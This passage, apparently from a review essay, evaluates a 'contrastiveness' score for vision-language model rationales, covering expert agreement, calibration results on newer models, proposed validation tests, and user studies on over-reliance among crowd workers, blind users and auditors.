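Discriminability and ECE compare the score with whether the answer is correct. He and colleagues also compared it with people's judgements of the rationales. The two experts who judged Visual Fidelity, one of them an author of the paper, judged the contrastiveness of the 100 rationales without seeing the images. They decided whether each rationale supported its answer and ruled out all the others. The researchers again counted an automatic score of 0.5 or more as a yes.

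The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two experts had a kappa of 0.46 with each other, and the score had a kappa of 0.44 with one expert and 0.39 with the other. If half of each set of judgments were yes, chance agreement would be 50%, and these kappas would mean agreement on about 73%, 72% and 70% of the rationales.

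The score therefore agrees with an expert almost as often as another expert does. This is some of the best evidence that it measures what its name suggests, because the experts, like the entailment model, had only the text. But agreement between experts is a low standard if two of them disagree on about a quarter of the cases. With 100 rationales, each kappa is also uncertain by roughly ±0.17, so the differences between the three values mean little.

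Some of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions. One expert might fail a rationale that rules out only two of three alternatives, while another might pass it because the third seems far-fetched. Asking experts about one alternative at a time would remove this source of disagreement and show which alternatives the score is wrong about.

### Results on newer models

All three VLMs are old by late 2026. LLaVA-v1.5-7B dates from 2023, the GPT-4o version from May 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from early 2025. No figures for the discriminability or ECE of contrastiveness appear to have been published for newer VLMs. ExCritique uses a newer model for scoring, but its rationales come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Hossain and colleagues did not repeat the test against correctness.

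Repeating the test on the best current models would require harder questions. GPT-4o answered 91.0% of the 500 A-OKVQA questions correctly, which leaves 45 errors. A model with 98% accuracy would make only ten, too few to estimate their mean score reliably. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of ten has a standard error of about 0.09, nearly as large as most of the differences in the results above.

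In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested stated confidence in newer models. They had two sizes of Qwen3-VL reason about a question, answer it and rate their confidence from 0 to 10.

| Model | ECE, A-OKVQA | AUROC, A-OKVQA | ECE, MMMU-Pro | AUROC, MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.022 | 0.584 | 0.474 | 0.610 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.057 | 0.642 | 0.518 | 0.579 |

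As with LLaVA, calibration is good on A-OKVQA and poor on MMMU-Pro, but AUROC is low on both. The 4B model's ECE on A-OKVQA is very low, at 0.022, yet its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking its reasoning on any of them.

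Confident errors by newer models often involve a false detail, so it is still necessary to check the image as well. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a manual review of 1,000 responses in which confident wrong answers came mainly from visual hallucination, and also from relying on prior expectations instead of the image.

The closest result on explanations comes from image classification. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4, a few labelled pictures from each of two to four classes. The models then classified a new picture and explained their choice. A GPT-5 model rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including local discriminativeness, which is how well an explanation names features that distinguish the chosen class from the others. Models were more often right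 when they named such features.

That supports the link between contrast and correctness, but the judge had the picture, the candidate classes and the chosen label as input, so it could often infer whether the label was right. This may have influenced its rating of the explanation. On a sample of 192 cases, its ratings of local discriminativeness had a rank correlation of 0.656 with the mean rating of three researchers.

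### A right answer and a good rationale

All the comparisons with correctness assume that a good score for rationales should be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. This is reasonable if the score is meant to warn users who cannot see the image that an answer may be wrong. But it does not work as a definition of a contrastive rationale, because a right answer can have a poor rationale and a wrong answer can have a persuasive one.

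*Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026) reports that some models solved visual puzzles through badly flawed reasoning, while others set out the right logic and then chose the wrong option. The e-ViL benchmark, as described in Ambsdorf's *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2022), had already scored a model's answers and explanations separately. Ambsdorf adds a third evaluation target, faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the answer.

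Suppose the clock in the photograph shows three, so that "afternoon" is the right answer, and consider four short rationales.

| Rationale | Answer it defends | Answer correct? | Contrastiveness should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is light and the clock's hands point to three. | afternoon | yes | high, about 0.95 |
| It is light and there is a clock on the building. | afternoon | yes | low, about 0.33 |
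| It is light and the clock's hands are black. | afternoon | yes | low, about 0.33 |
| It is light and the clock's hands point to twelve. | noon | no | high, about 0.95 |

Daylight rules out only dawn, which leaves three options and a score of about 1/3. An ideal contrastiveness score would give the values in the last column. It would average 0.54 for the right answers and give 0.95 for the wrong one, so its discriminability would be −0.41. These four cases are not typical, but they show that a low or negative result can come from the model's rationales rather than a flaw in the score.

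A score can predict whether an answer is correct without measuring whether the rationale rules out the other answers. A program that ignored the rationale and rated each answer by its general plausibility might do well on A-OKVQA. Optimising a score for low expected calibration error (ECE) could therefore make it worse at judging rationales.

There is evidence of such a split in stated confidence. Yang and colleagues compared a model's confidence after sound reasoning with its confidence after the same reasoning with one error inserted. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the error lowered confidence by only 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the model for calibration made its confidence match its accuracy much better, reducing mean ECE over ten benchmarks from 0.432 to 0.116, but it did not make confidence more sensitive to errors in the reasoning. The drop after an error became slightly smaller, at 0.053.

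### A direct test of rationale quality

Testing whether contrastiveness measures the quality of a rationale requires knowing which visible details decide the question. Some datasets already annotate these details. *VER-Bench* (Qiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 374 questions with 614 visual clues, which human experts checked and marked with boxes. The clues occupy an average of 0.25% of the image, so they are easy to overlook. A language model separately scores whether an answer is correct, how many of the clues the response covers, and how relevant its evidence is to its own answer.

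| Model | Correct answers | Clue coverage | Relevance to own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 35.2 | 16.5 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.9 | 29.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 46.7 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 79.0 | 67.9 | 90.7 |

All four models cite evidence that suits their own answers, even when most of those answers are wrong. Clue coverage varies far more between models and rises with accuracy. This supports checking rationales for omissions, though a comparison of four models provides little evidence about individual rationales. The clues point to the right answer in general, and the annotations do not record which alternative each clue rules out.

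*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) provides annotated regions for a wider range of visual concepts, including colours, textures and spatial relations. It uses these regions to test whether a model's internal visual evidence for a word falls in the right place. The best of the 26 models had a pointing accuracy of 38.7%, compared with 5.7% for random choice. This tests internal grounding, so it does not show whether a written rationale is good. However, the regions could help annotators locate the details a rationale should cite.

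A direct test of contrastiveness could build on these resources as follows.

1. Choose questions with a fixed set of options. For each wrong option, have two people independently write down a visible detail that rules it out and mark the detail in the image. If they find none, they record that the image does not decide between the options.
2. For each question, write a rationale that cites the deciding detail. Make a second version that replaces this detail with a true but irrelevant one of similar length, and a third with a false detail that favours a wrong option. Pair the third version with that wrong answer.
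3. Calculate contrastiveness for every version. Record how often the version with the deciding detail scores higher than the one with the irrelevant detail. Chance is 50%, and 200 pairs would be enough to tell a success rate of 70% from chance.
4. Check that the version with the false detail gets a high contrastiveness score and that the verifier rejects the detail. If contrastiveness is low, the entailment model has missed the argument. If the verifier accepts the detail, the fault is in the visual check.
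5. Collect rationales that VLMs wrote themselves, and have people mark which wrong options each one rules out with a true detail. Compare these marks with the scores separately for right and wrong answers.

The last step, which looks only at right answers, matters most for deciding what the contrastiveness score measures, because correctness is then constant and cannot explain why one rationale scores higher than another. If the score still rises with the number of options a rationale rules out, it measures something about the rationale's text. If it doesn't, the score's success on A-OKVQA probably comes from how plausible the answers are.

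The annotators should keep questions that can't be answered from the image. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) offers a model for this, with a dataset that includes an explanation of why the visual evidence is insufficient for each unanswerable question. An expert judged 93 of 100 sampled annotations completely correct. No honest rationale can rule out every alternative on an unanswerable question, so a high contrastiveness score there is a sign that something is wrong.

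Language models could write the different versions, but people would have to check them. When Yang and colleagues used a model to insert false visual details into accurate descriptions, an independent model that could see the image identified the flawed version in only 75.5% of pairs. Some of the edits it missed may have been too subtle, and others may not have been errors. Pairs for a contrastiveness test need to meet a stricter standard, because a change that doesn't affect which answers the rationale rules out should not change the score.

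## Showing the result to users and auditors

Scoring rationales is meant to help people decide which answers to believe. A plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), several studies have found that explanations make people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it is right. Only experiments with people can show whether a score corrects this, because a score can separate right from wrong answers on average without changing what anyone believes.

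### How plausible explanations affect people

The harm is clearest in fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had five groups of 16 people judge 20 claims each as true or false. One group had no help, and another read explanations in which GPT-3.5 gave a verdict and defended it. When the verdict was right, people who read explanations judged 87% of the claims correctly, compared with 61% without help. When it was wrong, they judged 35% correctly, compared with 49% without help.

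Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, studied visual question answering with systems that are now several generations old. They gave the systems some images in greyscale and selected questions that the systems answered correctly in colour but wrongly in greyscale. The 160 participants always saw the images in colour and didn't know that the systems had seen some in greyscale. Half saw only the answers, and the other half also saw explanations.

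When the systems answered wrongly, explanations raised their mean competence ratings from 1.60–1.91 to 1.88–2.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants also rated the systems' colour recognition higher, although the systems had received no colour information. One explanation described the trees in a greyscale photo as green, which was easy to guess. But the explanations didn't make participants accept more wrong answers. They identified 88% of the wrong answers as wrong without explanations and 90% with them, presumably because they could check the picture, which a blind user can't do.

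He and colleagues ran a supplementary study that comes closer to a blind user's position. Participants judged LLaVA's answers to A-OKVQA questions without seeing the images, first from the answer alone, then with the rationale, and finally with a score or description added. Averaged over seven groups, the share of "unsure" judgements fell from 71% to 24% after participants read the rationale. When they did decide, they were right about 60% of the time both before and after reading it. As a share of all judgements, right ones rose from about 17% to 46%, and wrong ones from about 12% to 30%.

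*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study in which explanations did not increase over-reliance (accepting an answer when it is wrong) compared with no explanation. Users often relied on separate evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Someone who has only a VLM's rationale has no such evidence to check it against.

### Judging answers without the image

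The main user study by He and colleagues tested whether scores help people who see only the text. They chose 100 A-OKVQA questions, half of which LLaVA had answered correctly. Participants saw the question, the answer and the rationale, then marked the answer "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". Each person saw five right answers and five wrong ones without knowing the split. A right judgement added ten cents to a bonus, a wrong one subtracted ten cents, and "unsure" left it unchanged.

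Each condition had 30 participants and 300 judgements. The table shows eight of the 14 conditions. Accuracy excludes "unsure" responses, while the next two columns give shares of all 150 judgements of wrong answers and all 150 judgements of right answers.

| Shown with the rationale | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% | 8.7% |
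| Random number, as general confidence | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% | 14.3% |
| Contrastiveness, under its own description | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Contrastiveness, as general confidence | 69.1% | 50.0% | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Names of the alternatives still open | 61.3% | 56.7% | 16.0% | 6.0% |
| Visual Fidelity, under its own description | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| Lists of confirmed and unconfirmed details | 68.6% | 45.3% | 11.3% | 9.7% |
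| Product of the two scores, as general confidence | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% | 9.3% |

The product of contrastiveness and Visual Fidelity did best, raising accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reducing the acceptance of wrong answers by 15.4 points. People still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

Showing people a random number also reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, about two-thirds as much as the product did. Low numbers presumably made people hesitate regardless of the rationale. But people also rejected more right answers, and accuracy hardly changed. The acceptance rate for wrong answers is therefore a poor measure by itself, since a warning that made people reject everything would reduce it to zero.

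Based on the published rates, about 44 of the 150 judgements of wrong answers were outright rejections with the rationale alone, 50 with the random number and 69 with the product. The product therefore helped people recognise errors, while much of the random number's effect was to move people from "correct" to "unsure".

Showing the contrastiveness score with its own description raised the number of rejections only to about 48. Most of the gain in accuracy came from people accepting more right answers, about 127 out of 150 instead of 118. That is a real benefit, but the score is supposed to warn people about wrong answers.

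Accuracy was 64.1% when the score was labeled as the AI's confidence that the explanation rules out the other choices, and 69.1% when the same score was labeled as confidence that the explanation is correct. The second label may be easier to use because it is closer to the question people have to answer. However, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. He et al. conclude that labels made little difference, which is a fair reading of all their comparisons.

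When people saw the alternatives that the rationale hadn't ruled out, their accuracy was only 61.3%, and they rejected more right answers than when they saw the rationale alone. For the clock photo, this message would name "afternoon" but not mention that the rationale omits the time on the clock, so the reader would have two candidate answers and no new way to decide between them. People did better when they saw which visual details the verifier had confirmed, perhaps because a false detail is a direct reason to doubt the rationale.

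He and colleagues also argue that better-calibrated scores help users more. They found that calibration error explained about 60% of the variation in user accuracy, but they compared only four scores, which is too few to rule out chance.

### How far the results carry over

He and colleagues recruited online crowd workers in the United States who had university degrees, but did not recruit blind people. Sighted people who cannot see one photograph may judge its description differently from people who rely on such descriptions every day. The study also made participants wait for the time it takes to read the explanation, plus ten seconds, before responding, and people using a phone in a shop may be less patient.

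On VizWiz, He and colleagues tested only Visual Fidelity, because they had no contrastiveness scores when they selected the questions. Accuracy rose from 59.4% with the rationale alone to 64.7% with the Visual Fidelity score and 69.1% with the lists of details. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 44.7% and 42.0%. There is still no evidence that showing contrastiveness helps with blind users' questions.

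Half of the answers in the study were wrong, far more than people should expect from a good current model on everyday questions. If a model gave 1,000 answers, 950 of them right, and people behaved as they did in the study, they would accept about 30 wrong answers and reject 133 right ones with the rationale alone. With the product score, they would accept about 23 wrong answers and reject 83 right ones. Most of the benefit would then come from rejecting fewer right answers rather than catching more wrong ones. People may also become less careful with a model that is nearly always right, which would make these figures too optimistic.

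### Giving people competing arguments

A system can give people arguments for different answers instead of scoring one rationale. In another condition of the fact-checking study, Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. Seeing both arguments raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% where the one-sided explanation had been wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation had been right.

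On these figures, showing both arguments improves overall accuracy only if the one-sided explanation is right less than 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time. For every 100 claims judged with a model that is right 95% of the time, people shown both arguments would misjudge about 13 that they would otherwise have got right, and correct only about one error. That could be worthwhile for identifying medication, but not for choosing a shirt.

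Si and colleagues call the paired arguments a contrastive explanation, but neither argument has to mention anything that decides between the two verdicts. In 41.8% of cases, people chose the side that seemed more convincing. In another 26.9%, both arguments reached the same conclusion, often because GPT-3.5 failed to argue for its assigned side. Newer models probably fail this way less often, so users would lose a useful clue.

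In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) used explanations that focus on the difference between two options. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, including a 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. For her, the one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, but Pilates does more for flexibility.

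Participants over-relied on the AI equally with both kinds of explanation, following 58% of its wrong suggestions in each case. This is not strong evidence against contrastive explanations, because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative they presented was wrong too, so comparing the two couldn't lead anyone to the right answer. The result depends, as the contrastiveness score does, on whether the true answer is among the alternatives.

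The contrastive explanations did help people learn. When Buçinca and colleagues tested people without AI immediately after the task, those who had read contrastive explanations chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had read one-sided explanations and 32% for those who had never had AI help. It is unclear how long the improvement lasts. A similar effect might help auditors learn which details to look for in images. It would help blind users less, because they would still need someone to tell them what the image shows.

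### What blind users need

Interviews with blind and low-vision people show problems that crowd workers are unlikely to have. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that participants trusted AI less when an error would be more serious, as with medicine. They often blamed themselves when a model failed, since they could not tell whether the cause was a bad photograph or a bad prediction. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people using a conversational VLM, trust also depended on the task and the stakes, but some novices trusted the system from the start. One participant believed what it read from packages because they assumed "the app would not invent information."

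Many blind people already check image descriptions by trying the same picture in several apps. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) built on this practice in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. Their prototype collects three descriptions from each of three models. It can list all nine, merge them into one description that includes the variations ("the chair is red, pink, or magenta"), or summarise where the models agree and disagree. It presents everything as text so a screen reader can read it aloud, and by default it counts how many responses support each version.

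Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested the prototype. With the merged description and summary, they identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with a single description. Fourteen preferred seeing variations, and 11 ranked the summary as their favourite format. Participants rated the descriptions as less reliable, which is an improvement only if they doubt the claims that are actually unreliable. Models that make the same mistake will also agree, so agreement between models doesn't prove that a claim is correct.

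This is the best evidence so far that blind people can use information about competing answers. It doesn't test contrastiveness, but the disagreements it collects could serve as the alternatives for a contrastiveness score.

What the user can do with a warning also matters. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze, but made no difference when the maze was easy to solve anyway. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A rationale about a photograph may give a blind user nothing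 to check, so the application should suggest an easy check.

These results suggest the following design for an application, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

- Give one overall verdict in plain words, based on the product of the two scores, and make the numbers available on request.
- Name any detail that the verifier could not confirm, since this was the most successful description in the tests.
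- Name the strongest rival answer only together with the detail that would decide the matter. For the clock photo, the message could be that it might be afternoon, because the explanation does not give the time on the clock.
- If the photograph is too dark or blurred, state this and explain how to retake it, so that users don't have to guess whether they or the model made the mistake.
- Leave out contrastiveness for questions about colours and labels, where masking can remove the evidence.
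- For medicine and other dangerous mistakes, suggest a sighted person or another independent check even when the scores are high.

Designers should also test any score against a random number shown in the same format. Otherwise they can't tell whether users respond to the information in the score or merely become more cautious when they see a number.

### What auditors need

Auditors can look at the image, but they may have thousands of rationales to review. When Hossain and colleagues interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners before designing ExCritique, one said that they usually inspect a sample and find this "not very satisfactory". Others wanted to see the distribution of scores first and then examples from it. One also wanted the system to explain how it calculated each score.

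In the test of ExCritique, 16 people with machine learning experience, most of them PhD students, looked for faulty rationales or questionable scores. They spent ten minutes using ExCritique and ten using a spreadsheet-style interface. Both interfaces contained the images, rationales, scores and supporting details, but only ExCritique let people filter examples by several scores at once. Participants flagged an average of 2.44 examples with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet.

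The difference of 0.75 is only just significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.47. Nobody checked whether the flagged problems were real, so the extra ones may include false alarms. Participants felt they understood the rationales and scores better with ExCritique, but their trust in the scores did not change significantly. They rated its usability slightly below the spreadsheet's (69.7 against 72.5 out of 100), and some found its map of examples cluttered.

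Filters help because careful reading is slow. Participants opened about six examples in ten minutes with ExCritique, and at that rate 500 rationales would take more than 13 hours. One participant could find rationales with high contrastiveness and low Concept Attribution "with two clicks", but had to scroll in the spreadsheet. A sortable table may be enough for someone who needs to inspect only a few cases.

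For each rationale, an auditor should be able to see the image, the original and masked text, the entailment probability of every option, and the verifier's questions and replies. The auditor can then tell whether a low contrastiveness score comes from a missing detail, overlapping options or masking. A single combined score worked best for the crowd workers, but an auditor can't identify the cause from it alone.

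Auditors also need two samples. The first, wrong answers with high contrastiveness, is good for finding serious failures but doesn't show how common they are. The second is a random sample, including rationales with unremarkable scores, which auditors can use to estimate how often those failures occur. In the random sample, auditors should record their own judgement of each rationale before they see its scores, because even a random number changed what people in the study by He and colleagues were willing to believe.
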